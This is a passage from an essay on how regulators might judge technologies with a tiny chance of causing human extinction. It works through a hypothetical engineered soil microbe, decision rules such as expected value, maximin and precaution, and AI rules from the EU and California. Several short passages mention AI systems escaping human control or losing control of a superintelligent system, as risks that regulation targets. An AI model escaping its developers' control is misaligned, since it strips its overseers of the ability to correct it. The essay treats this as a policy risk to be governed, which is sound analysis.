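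These arguments and scenarios don't measure how far AI has changed the chance of a war. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the judgement of 272 experts. One described a "transition from discrete technological risks to systemic civilizational risks". Another estimated that drones enhanced by AI had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 extra casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. If an expert's range for past casualties is that wide, figures for future wars are bound to be very rough.

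AI could also amplify other risks without linking them much. Suppose there is an even chance that it triples two otherwise independent risks, from 1 per cent each to 3 per cent. Each risk then averages 2 per cent, and the chance of both is 0.05 per cent, only slightly more than the 0.04 per cent for two independent risks of that size. The link would be much stronger if the same AI system ran the power grid, the hospitals and the food supply, because one fault could then bring down all three.

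### Why case-by-case approval fails

Regulators usually judge applications one at a time. Suppose the limit for any one approval is a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. The microbe, at 2.1 in 100,000, passes, and so does every later microbe with the same risk. Suppose the government also wants to keep the total risk from all such releases below 1 in 1,000. If the risks are independent, the first 47 releases keep the total just below that limit, and the 48th pushes it over, even though each one met the limit for a single approval. If each release used its full allowance of 1 in 10,000, the 11th would push the total over.

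Quite possibly nobody would notice. The 48 approvals might come from a dozen agencies in different countries, with only four from each. As with aerosol purchases, no single decision would look like the cause of the problem.

Interactions between the microbes add to the total risk. Soil bacteria swap genes, but each safety report might consider only one engineered microbe in otherwise ordinary soil. With 48 microbes, there are 1,128 possible pairs. If each pair had a 1 in a million chance of producing something that caused extinction, the pairs would add about 1.1 in 1,000, which is more than the total from the 48 microbes acting separately. Each new microbe forms a pair with every one already released, so the same microbe adds more risk if it is released later. The 48th forms 47 pairs, yet it adds only about 6.8 in 100,000, including its own separate risk, which is still within the limit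 for a single approval.

The total could also be too high. Most of the 2.1 in 100,000 comes from doubts about the safety report and from unlisted dangers. If all 48 reports rely on the same theory of soil life, they may all be right or all be wrong. At the extreme, a single fact of nature would determine whether every release was safe, and 48 releases would be hardly more dangerous than one. But the regulator would need evidence for this, because any unforeseen dangers are likely to differ between microbes with different genes.

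### When benefits add up too

A regulator who goes by expected deaths might see no reason to treat the 48th release differently from the first. If we ignore the pairs, 48 microbes would save 480 million lives and cause about 8 million expected deaths. That is about 60 lives saved for each expected death, the same as for the first microbe, so if the first release was worth the risk, the others are too. This is a fair reply, so a limit on the total needs some justification beyond expected deaths.

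The reply assumes that the 48th microbe saves as many lives as the first. If the early releases ended most hunger, the later ones could save fewer people, while their risks would stay the same or grow. A microbe with a risk of 2.1 in 100,000 causes 168,000 expected deaths, so it has to save at least that many lives to be worthwhile. Once the risks from pairs are included, the 48th would have to save about 540,000.

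A limit on total risk also makes the order of applications important. If the first 47 microbes only made lawns greener, they would use up nearly all the permitted risk before anyone applied to release one that helped feed people.

Some technologies also reduce other risks. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a nuclear war wipes out humanity this century, and that ending hunger would lower that chance by a twentieth. The microbe would then remove a risk of 5 in 100,000 and add one of 2.1 in 100,000, so refusing it would leave humanity in more danger. Baum and colleagues mention food stockpiles, seed banks and refuges as measures that could help in several catastrophes, and these seem to carry little risk of their own.

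Claims that a technology will reduce other risks are easy to make and hard to check, so they need the same scrutiny as a safety report. An AI company could say that its systems will detect new viruses sooner, and a critic could answer that the systems will help people make new viruses. If there is only a 1 in 4 chance that ending hunger would make nuclear war less likely, the expected reduction in risk falls from 5 in 100,000 to 1.25 in 100,000, and the microbe would add more risk than it removed.

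## Choosing a rule for accepting or refusing a risk

The regulator now has an estimate of the chance that the microbe causes extinction, 2.1 in 100,000, and must decide whether that is too high. People who agree on the estimate can still reach different decisions if they follow different rules or disagree about which people to count.

### Expected value and benefit-cost analysis

If we count only people alive today, the microbe causes 168,000 expected deaths and saves 10 million lives, so a regulator who goes by expected value approves it.

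The best argument for the rule is that it works well over many decisions. An agency that approves thousands of drugs, roads and pesticides will be lucky with some and unlucky with others. If it always picks the option with the fewest expected deaths, it will almost certainly lose fewer people in the long run than one that doesn't. The argument is weaker for extinction, because after one unlucky decision there would be no later ones to make up for it.

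Benefit-cost analysis uses much the same method, usually in money. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $9.4 million for a statistical life, the lives the microbe saves are worth $94 trillion, and the expected deaths cost about $1.6 trillion. But analysts who price extinction directly can get very different answers. Phillips-Robins mentions a "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion by the American judge Richard Posner. That is $75,000 a person, less than a hundredth of the department's figure, and at that value the microbe's risk would cost only $12.6 billion.

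Extinction would also prevent all later births. Suppose there would be 2 trillion of them, or 100 million a year for 20,000 years. At a risk of 2.1 in 100,000, the expected loss rises to about 42 million lives, and a regulator who goes by expected value would now refuse. The break-even risk is about 5 in a million. At the safety report's figure of 1 in a million, the expected loss would be 2 million lives, and the regulator would approve.

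Economists usually discount later costs and benefits, counting those in each year slightly less than those in the year before. At 3 per cent a year, those 2 trillion lives count for about as much as 3.3 billion present ones, and the microbe passes again. The economist Martin Weitzman complained in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) that people can defend almost any answer about the distant future by choosing a suitable rate. Discounting makes sense for money because people can invest it and because it matters less to them as they get richer, but neither reason shows that a life matters less because it begins later.

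### Fat tails

An expected value is useful only if it approaches a fixed number as the analyst includes rarer and worse outcomes. Suppose a disaster could cut the world's income to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. A standard formula in economics implies that each further halving is about twice as bad as the one before. If each is also only a quarter as likely as the last, the later outcomes soon add almost nothing to the expected loss. But if each is half as likely, every outcome adds about the same amount, and the expected loss grows without limit.

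Probabilities that fall this slowly form a *fat tail*, as they do for share prices. Phillips-Robins notes that the American stock market's biggest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 per cent, while the expected maximum under a normal distribution (a bell curve) was about 16 per cent. Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail, so nobody is twice as tall as the average adult.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave a reason to expect fat tails wherever experience is limited. Suppose future warming follows a bell curve, but scientists have to estimate its width from a finite number of observations. The curve may be wider than it looks, so they must average over all the possible widths. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, which no finite amount of data can remove. Weitzman combined this with the usual assumption about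 how badly people suffer as their income approaches zero, and found that society should be willing to give up any share of its income, however large, to avoid the risk. He called this the *dismal theorem*.

To show that the theorem might matter in practice, Weitzman drew on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He estimated that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, there was a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They now look high, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a 90 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 2 and 5°C of warming.

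The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to losses, and only if suffering grows without limit as income approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined an asteroid that governments could deflect for $10 trillion. If suffering did grow without limit, they should pay even at a 1 in 10^20 chance of impact, or a far smaller one, which nobody would do. He also found that the tail of past collapses in consumption was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

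Nordhaus is right that no real loss is infinite, but Weitzman had anticipated this and limited the loss in his own model by giving the survival of civilisation a finite price. If that price is 100 times a year's consumption per person, an analyst has to consider disasters that destroy up to 99 per cent of consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the analyst has to consider losses of up to 99.9 per cent. The answer therefore depends heavily on a price that nobody knows how to set. The microbe case has the same weakness, because the worst outcome is extinction and the result depends on how many future lives the regulator counts.

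Weitzman had another reply, which Rendall develops with an example in an early draft of *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017). Suppose one adviser puts the chance of your house burning down this year at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. You are 60 per cent confident that the first is right. Full cover costs $200 and would pay $500,000. If you weight the two estimates by your confidence in each, the cover is worth about $230, so you should buy it even though you think the second adviser is probably wrong. This argument doesn't depend on infinity. The same reasoning explains why a 1 in 100 doubt about the microbe's safety report accounted for most of the risk.

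### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

There could be far more than 2 trillion future people. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) discusses a calculation by Bostrom, who considered a 1 per cent chance that civilisation will support 10^52 happy lives. Given that chance, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a percentage point has a higher expected value than saving a billion people.

With numbers like these, the microbe's break-even risk falls to 1 in 10^43, and no safety argument could show that a risk was that small. Refusing wouldn't solve the problem, because it also carries some risk of extinction, for instance through a war caused by hunger. The 10 million lives would hardly affect the decision, since the regulator would choose whichever option seemed to leave a lower chance of extinction, even if the difference was one in a trillion.

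Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. In the version known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save an astronomical number of people in return. You don't believe the promise, but if the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that the stranger will keep it gives handing over the wallet a higher expected value than refusing.

One reply is that the stranger's promise should become less believable as the number grows. Phillips-Robins points out that a claim to save ten lives may be plausible, while a claim to save billions suggests that something has gone wrong in the evaluation. If the probability falls faster than the number rises, bigger promises are worth less. This reply works well against strangers who invent numbers, but less well against Bostrom's calculation, which is based on the size of the universe and how long it may last.

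Another reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero. But a regulator who ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 could also ignore the microbe's 2.1 in 100,000 by dividing it into 21 separate routes to disaster, each with a probability of 1 in a million. *Exceeding Expectations* tries to find a less arbitrary dividing line. It uses *stochastic dominance*, under which one option beats another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. When people are already very uncertain about how good the world will be, this principle often supports the option with the highest expected value, but it doesn't require them to pursue extremely small chances of enormous gains.

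It is hard to reject fanaticism altogether. Most people would give up saving one life for certain to have a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million. They would probably also accept another tiny cut in the probability in return for a vastly larger number of lives. After about 1.4 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is down to one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory has one of three unattractive results: a minute chance of a huge gain can outweigh any certain good, people may pass up an unlimited gain to avoid a slight increase in risk, or A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, would rather accept fanaticism, partly because avoiding it can make the right choice depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as what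 happened in ancient Egypt.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory answer to this. The regulator can still take the microbe's risk seriously, because a probability of 2.1 in 100,000 is not tiny in the relevant sense. Drivers put on seat belts for journeys with a much smaller chance of a fatal crash. With so many lives at stake, the regulator can refuse a risk of this size without being fanatical, as long as an uncertain number like 10^52 doesn't settle the matter.

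### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin requires none of these calculations. A regulator who follows it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of releasing the microbe is extinction. If the worst outcome of refusing is that 10 million people starve to death, the regulator refuses, even if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting an idea from John Rawls, would use maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about doing better than the safe option, and face an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. Someone with a comfortable pension would be sensible to decline a bet they don't understand. But the regulator has reason to care a lot about 10 million lives, so the microbe case doesn't meet the second condition. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, makes the same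 point about most policy decisions, where the outcomes short of disaster also differ in important ways.

Maximin ignores too much when it is used without those conditions. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 per cent chance of harming millions of people in a way the trials missed. A regulator following maximin would have to reject this drug and, for the same reason, almost every other new drug.

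Maximin can also fail to give any answer. No policy on pandemics rules out the worst pandemic, so every policy has the same worst case. The same may be true of the choice about the microbe. If refusing it could lead to a nuclear war that kills everyone, accepting and refusing both have extinction as their worst outcome, and maximin no longer favours refusing.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle comes in weaker and stronger versions. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version would have supported the early American ban on most chlorofluorocarbon spray cans. Few people disagree with it, but it gives little guidance on hard cases because somebody still has to work out which measures are cost-effective.

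The strong version of the precautionary principle requires serious precautions whenever people cannot rule out serious harm. The best argument for this is that proof can come too late. Chlorofluorocarbons stay in the air for decades, so if a government had waited for certainty before acting, the damage would have continued long afterward.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Research on dangerous viruses might cause a pandemic or help to stop one, so the principle seems to prohibit both the research and a ban on it. Releasing the microbe might cause extinction, and refusing to release it would let 10 million people die, so the regulator cannot rule out serious harm either way.

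A common reply is to reserve the principle for the worst harms, such as extinction. The deaths from hunger would then no longer trigger it, though the possible war still might. Rendall answers that for most actions we have no more reason to fear acting than abstaining, and that the principle should apply only where there is a well-understood way for one option to cause a catastrophe. This helps exclude fanciful stories, but the regulator still has to judge which stories are well founded and compare their probabilities. If a war caused by hunger is more likely to end humanity than the microbe is, precaution favours releasing the microbe.

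The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky raised a different objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that societies become safer largely by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. A rule that forbids any trial until somebody has shown it to be safe stops people from discovering what would make them safer, and leaves them with the dangers they already have. Vaccines and anaesthetics killed some patients while doctors were learning to use them, and a regulator that demanded proof of safety first might never have allowed either.

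Wildavsky's argument depends on somebody surviving to learn from the mistake, and nobody would if the microbe killed everyone. This objection applies only to trials that could go wrong on that scale. A trial that killed all the wheat in a sealed greenhouse would teach the scientists a great deal and harm nobody outside it. A regulator persuaded by Wildavsky could therefore encourage small, contained trials and still refuse a first open-air test that put the whole world at risk.

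### The ruin argument

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and his colleagues defend a strict version of precaution for global, irreversible harm in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014). They compare humanity to a gambler who may survive a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin many times but will eventually go broke if he keeps taking it. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

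They do not apply this to every danger. An accident at a nuclear power station can be terrible, but its effects are mostly local, so they think benefit-cost analysis is appropriate for nuclear power on a small scale. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because these can spread and breed with wild plants, and because farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas. By their reasoning, the soil microbe would be an even clearer case for refusal.

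The distinction between local and global harm is useful because people can recover from a local mistake and learn from it, as Wildavsky wanted. Taleb and colleagues are also right that doubts about a scientific model are usually a reason for more caution when the worst outcome is ruin, because a wider range of possible outcomes makes ruin more likely.

But the argument from repetition doesn't show that a single risk is unacceptable. If people kept releasing microbes with this same risk, the chance of extinction would reach 50% only after about 33,000 releases. The argument also depends on the risk staying the same each time. If each new microbe were half as risky as the last, the total risk could never exceed 4.2 in 100,000, however many microbes people released. Repetition is a good reason to limit the total risk, but not to treat every risk as a certainty.

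Taleb and colleagues also argue that extinction is permanent, so its harm is effectively infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even the smallest chance of it. Nordhaus's asteroid example shows the consequence of this reasoning. Rendall adds that if extinction were infinitely bad, every option with any chance of causing it would be equally bad, since infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Refusing the microbe also has some chance of leading to extinction, so the argument would give no reason to prefer refusal.

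They try to avoid this by treating natural risks as practically zero, arguing that life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. But most species that ever lived have died out, so life's long survival is weak evidence that any one species will survive. Humanity might also need new technology to survive some of the things that killed other species.

### How much precaution can cost

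A cautious regulator could put off the decision and order more tests, but it would need to know when to stop. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that anyone who takes extinction seriously will find this hard to decide. Each further test takes money and time, and lives are lost that the technology would have saved. Munthe calls these losses the *price of precaution*. For ordinary dangers, they eventually outweigh the value of what another test could reveal. But if extinction is bad enough, another test always seems worthwhile, until testing has used up everything that people might have spent on clean water, hospitals or any other good purpose.

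The mathematician Olle Häggström has replied that the evidence for extinction risks is much better than that for the kind of threat Pascal had in mind, such as eternal damnation. Munthe answers that this only introduces an arbitrary threshold for how good the evidence must be. Häggström has also said that he and others ask for only a modest effort. Munthe asks what justifies stopping there, given how much they say is at stake.

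Munthe overstates the problem if the loss is finite. If only living people count, testing could at most prevent the microbe's 168,000 expected deaths. Each day of delay means nearly 1,400 more deaths, so even a perfect test would justify waiting only about four months. A regulator who also counts 2 trillion future people has more reason to test, because they would otherwise refuse the microbe. Tests that might make release acceptable could then justify years of work, but the gain still can't exceed the 10 million lives that the microbe would save. The black hole arises only if the loss is infinite, or so large that nothing else matters.

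One of Munthe's two ways to set a limit is to ask whether some option is already good enough. Doctors should test a new drug for longer if patients already have a decent treatment than if they have none. Likewise, the microbe would need less testing if people are starving now than if ordinary food aid already reaches most of them. But Munthe admits that nobody has worked out what counts as good enough.

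The other way, which Munthe slightly prefers, is to set an end point before testing starts. People are reluctant to begin a project with no clear end, and once they have begun one, they tend to find reasons to continue. A regulator could announce two years of specified trials and commit to deciding from whatever results they produced. Munthe accepts that the choice of two years would be partly arbitrary, but an arbitrary limit is better than never testing or never finishing.

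### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Buchak's rule falls between expected value and maximin. It counts every outcome but allows people to give extra weight to the worse ones. The value of a choice with two possible outcomes is the value of the worse outcome plus the extra value of the better one multiplied by a function of the better one's probability. Using the probability itself gives ordinary expected value. A cautious person might square it, so that a 50 per cent chance of the better outcome counts as only 25 per cent.

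Buchak's example is someone choosing between music school and law school. They have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding as a musician, which would be worth 10 to them, and a 99 per cent chance of succeeding as a lawyer, which would be worth 1. Failure at either is worth 0. Music has the higher expected value, at 1 compared with 0.99 for law. If the probabilities are squared, law scores higher, at about 0.98 compared with 0.1 for music. Buchak thinks both choices are reasonable, because people can differ in how they balance avoiding a bad life against having a chance of a wonderful one.

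The regulator, however, is choosing for other people and doesn't know most of their attitudes to risk. Buchak proposes assuming that these people are as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. A driver who finds that the seat belts don't work needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Buchak's rough guess is that it would still be reasonable to care about the worse half of the outcomes nearly five times as much as the better half, but not much more. This corresponds to raising the probability to the power of 2.5 instead of squaring it.

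In Buchak's simplified model of climate policy, the choice of rule determines which policy is better for future people. Unrestricted emissions give them a 5 per cent chance of a disaster worth -10,000 and otherwise a benefit of 500. Cutting emissions reduces the chance of disaster to 1 per cent but removes the benefit. Unrestricted emissions have a slightly higher expected value, at -25 against -100. If the probability of avoiding disaster is squared, the scores become about -524 and -199, and cutting emissions is clearly better.

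For the microbe, by contrast, the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.999979, and squaring that gives about 0.999958. The weight on extinction therefore only doubles, from 2.1 to 4.2 in 100,000. Counting living people, the risk now weighs as much as 336,000 deaths, still far below 10 million, so the regulator approves. Even with a power of 2.5, the figure is 420,000. Reversing the decision would take a power of about 60, which would give the worst tenth of outcomes more than 99 per cent of the weight. Buchak would reject that as unreasonable, for much the same reason as she rejects maximin.

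The rule does not strongly protect humanity from small chances of extinction. It makes a large difference when the bad outcome is fairly likely or the options are close, as in the climate example. Buchak also justifies caution by what future people could reasonably complain about. This justification covers people who inherit a ruined climate, but not extinction, which would leave no future people to complain. The regulator can still count the lives that extinction would prevent as a loss, but would need a different argument for being especially cautious about losing them.

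### Where the verdicts differ

The table shows whether each rule would permit the risk at the safety report's original figure and at the regulator's higher one. These results assume that refusing could not itself lead to extinction and that each future life counts as much as a present one.

| Rule | 1 in a million, living people only | 2.1 in 100,000, living people only | 1 in a million, with 2 trillion future people | 2.1 in 100,000, with 2 trillion future people |
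|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Buchak's rule, squared | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ruin argument | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Expected value and Buchak's rule agree in all four cases. If Buchak's rule squares probabilities, the two would disagree only for risks between about 2.5 and 5 in a million when future people are counted, or between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 800 when they aren't.

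Supporters of expected value and maximin disagree about whether a decision should take probability into account at all. As long as extinction remains possible, more research on the microbe would not change the maximin verdict, so the two sides would have to argue about the rule itself. Followers of the ruin argument might change their minds if the developers could show that the microbe could not spread beyond the fields where farmers used it, because then it would no longer threaten everyone.

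Two regulators who both go by expected value and accept the figure of 2.1 in 100,000 can still disagree about future people. They don't have to agree on an exact number, because any number above about 470 billion leads to refusal if each future person counts as much as a living one. At 100 million births a year, humanity would reach that number in less than 5,000 years. If there would be 2 trillion future people, counting each as a quarter of a living person would still lead to refusal. Soil science can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much those lives matter and how long humanity would otherwise last.

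If both regulators count future people fully but only one trusts the original report, they disagree about the probability. More evidence could help, though perhaps less than they hope. The independent second safety argument considered earlier would reduce the risk from known dangers to about 2 in a million, which is below the break-even point of 5 in a million. But the allowance for unlisted dangers is 1 in 100,000, which alone is twice the break-even point. To approve the microbe, the regulator would have to believe that fewer than about 1 in 17,000 surprises would kill everyone, instead of the 1 in 5,000 assumed earlier, and nobody has the evidence to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

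## Setting limits, deciding who decides, and being able to stop

The regulator has been using a limit of 1 in 100,000 without saying where it came from. Other regulators have set numerical limits on accidents for decades, so it makes sense to check whether one of their limits would suit the microbe.

### Limits for power stations, aircraft and chemical plants

In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals meant to ensure that nuclear power stations did not add significantly to the dangers people nearby already faced. The chance that a reactor accident promptly kills someone living nearby should be no more than a thousandth of that person's chance of dying in any other accident. Americans had a roughly 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in other accidents each year, so the goal works out at about 1 in 2 million a year.

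Aircraft designers work to a limit of 1 in a billion per hour of flight for each type of failure that would bring an aircraft down. Regulators derived this limit from past accidents. Airliners had about one serious accident per million hours of flight, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so regulators allowed a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour for all such faults together. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally between them.

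Under the Dutch guideline for chemical plants, an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely, because people particularly dislike large disasters.

| Danger | Limit | Unit | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident kills a neighbour | 1 in 2 million | Per person per year | A thousandth of the risk from other accidents |
| Reactor core suffers damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year | Staff benchmark that stands in for the health goals |
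| Fault brings down an aircraft | 1 in a billion | Per flight hour, for each type of failure | A tenth of past accidents, divided by 100 |
| Dutch plant kills 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | Per plant per year | Starting point of a sliding scale |
| Dutch plant kills 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | Per plant per year | Ten times the deaths, so 100 times stricter |
| AI that could threaten the species (Price) | 1 in 10 million | Per "flight", which he leaves undefined | Rough rate of serious airline accidents |

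### Why these limits do not transfer to extinction

Regulators expect some of the accidents they tolerate to happen. If all 95 or so American reactors ran at the benchmark, one would suffer core damage about once a century. Engineers would learn from that accident, as they did from Three Mile Island, but an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

Extending the limits to larger disasters doesn't work either. The Dutch limit would be about 1 in 60 billion trillion a year for 8 billion deaths if it kept tightening in the same way, or 1 in 80 trillion if it fell only in proportion to the deaths. These differ by a factor of 800 million, and both are far smaller than the chance of an undetected mistake in any safety argument. A regulator who adopted either would in effect ban the technology.

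The reasoning behind the nuclear goal may be more useful than the number. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated, from how long humans have survived, that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. A thousandth of that is 1 in 14 million a year. The microbe's risk of 2.1 in 100,000 equals nearly 300 years of risk at that rate. But the natural risk could be far lower than the upper bound. The Commission also chose a thousandth for a danger that society would survive, so there is no special reason to use that fraction here.

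The unit of a limit also matters. A limit per flight hour works because flights are similar and easy to count. The microbe's release happens once, so its limit has to be per decision, with a separate cap on the total risk from many releases. AI would need a similar cap, because even a strict limit per model could allow a large total risk if companies released hundreds of models a year. Phillips-Robins suggests that a 0.01 per cent risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable while a 0.001 per cent risk of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory might not. That seems right, but the comparison means little until somebody says whether the figures are per year or per experiment.

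Most proposals for AI don't set a numerical limit on risk. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, which he called the "Compton constant" after the Trinity threshold. The calculation wouldn't determine what probability is acceptable. In 2024 Leonie Koessler and two colleagues had suggested that companies use a risk limit to choose *capability thresholds*, meaning levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Companies would then rely mainly on the thresholds, because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. These thresholds are practical because testers can measure what a model can do, but somebody still has to judge how dangerous each ability is.

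### European and Californian rules for AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who follow it must write down and justify their own criteria for accepting a *systemic risk*, such as people losing control of a model or a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. For each risk, they must define measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

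California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is less demanding. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents to the state. The law doesn't require them to keep the risk below any particular level. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe, new legislation increasingly uses such frameworks to hold developers to account, so developers' obligations depend largely on what they choose to put in them.

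SB 53 counts a disaster as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as the 50-person threshold, yet the law doesn't set a stricter standard as the toll rises.

The Californian law may also miss some of the models it was meant to cover, because it applies only to those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If better methods keep reducing the computing needed, a fixed threshold will cover fewer and fewer of the dangerous models.

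### What "foreseeable" leaves out

The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by its "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material risk". Read literally, these definitions would exclude every unknown unknown.

Courts usually read the word more broadly. In a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, Post Office workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps there, so the Post Office was liable. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that models can escape control would have no excuse if one escaped by an unexpected route, and a rule about foreseeable harm to soil life would cover the dead earthworms even though nobody had listed them.

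The word "foreseeable" excludes dangers of a wholly new kind. Before 1942, a burning atmosphere was not a foreseeable effect of an atomic bomb on any reading of the word. SB 53 is narrower still, because it covers only harm that comes from a single incident and in one of a few listed ways. The European code partly makes up for this exclusion by calling for developers to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour in their models. These tests might reveal a surprising ability, but they are less likely to reveal how the rest of the world would react to it.

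### Guidance for American agencies

In the United States, the White House also instructs regulators. Its *Circular A-4* explains how agencies should carry out benefit-cost analysis. In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed adding a passage on catastrophic risks, which would have agencies include fat tails in their calculations and also argue the case in words.

The circular applies only to formal regulations, so Phillips-Robins also drafted principles for everything else that agencies do, such as funding research on dangerous viruses. Under these principles, agencies would keep a register of relevant risks and would not ignore one just because its probability fell below an arbitrary cut-off. An executive order would also require each relevant agency to send the White House an annual plan with experts' estimates of the risks and proposals for reducing them.

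The Biden administration rewrote the circular in November 2023 and, among other changes, lowered the standard discount rate from 3 and 7 per cent to 2 per cent. At 7 per cent, a loss a century from now counts for about 1/870 of the same loss today, and at 2 per cent for about 1/7. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the new version and bring back the 2003 one.

In December 2022, Congress passed the closest equivalent to the annual plan, a law requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks. RAND, a research organisation, published the first assessment in 2024. The law requires an update only every ten years, which is very slow for AI. But the requirement has outlasted a change of president, which suggests that a limit on catastrophic risk should be set by statute.

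### Experts, judges and legislators

Choosing the limit means deciding how much risk other people should bear and whether 2 trillion future lives should count. The people who understand the technology are the best judges of how likely the microbe is to spread its genes, but they have no special authority on these questions. They often also have a stake in the answer, as almost everyone qualified to check the Large Hadron Collider did.

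Opponents of that collider went to court. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed one case in 2008, and in 2010 an appeals court held that the feared harm was too speculative for the plaintiffs to sue. Germany's constitutional court rejected another complaint, also in 2010. It held that the complainant had to give a coherent scientific reason to expect a disaster, however large that disaster might be.

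Johnson thinks judges can do better than this without settling the physics. They can instead examine how far the safety argument deserves trust, using four tests:

1. Could the underlying theory be defective, for instance because it is new or keeps changing?
2. Could the scientific work contain mistakes?
3. Have the experts believed each other too readily or neglected awkward possibilities?
4. Have money, careers or loyalties influenced the conclusion?

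The collider did badly on the first and last tests, although nobody has found any real danger. The method's main weakness is that a failed test shows that a report deserves less confidence, but not how large the risk is. A judge who stopped every project that failed a test would stop a lot of harmless research. The tests seem better suited to a milder remedy, such as ordering an outside review before the work continues.

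Legislators can set a limit, and voters can remove them if they set it badly. One American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would leave the technical work to specialists. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and pathogens, and independent examiners would check that companies had the safeguards each level requires. But legislators think about the next election, and most of the people exposed to the microbe can't vote in it because they are foreigners or not yet born.

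### Cremer and Kemp's case for democratic control

Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the people who study extinction are unrepresentative. They say that the field's most influential approach combines three uncommon beliefs: that humans should develop into something better, that the best future is the one with the largest total of well-being, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broad family of theories that includes the second belief.

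Cremer and Kemp argue that these beliefs affect the results. The approach originally defined "existential catastrophe" to include permanently failing to reach the highest possible level of technology. By that definition, a billion years of peaceful, fair and sustainable life without much new technology would be a catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Someone who accepted the definition might take large risks to avoid stagnation, which most people would probably find bizarre. Cremer and Kemp also worry that governments could use talk of extinction to justify dangerous emergency powers. They want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the ethics of the far future, and they want the public to deliberate about what to do.

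Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that ordinary benefit-cost analysis, counting only people alive today, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, concern about extinction doesn't have to depend on a niche philosophy. But they add that democratic governments should not impose greater sacrifices for the far future than their citizens would accept, and so they largely concede the critics' point about who should decide.

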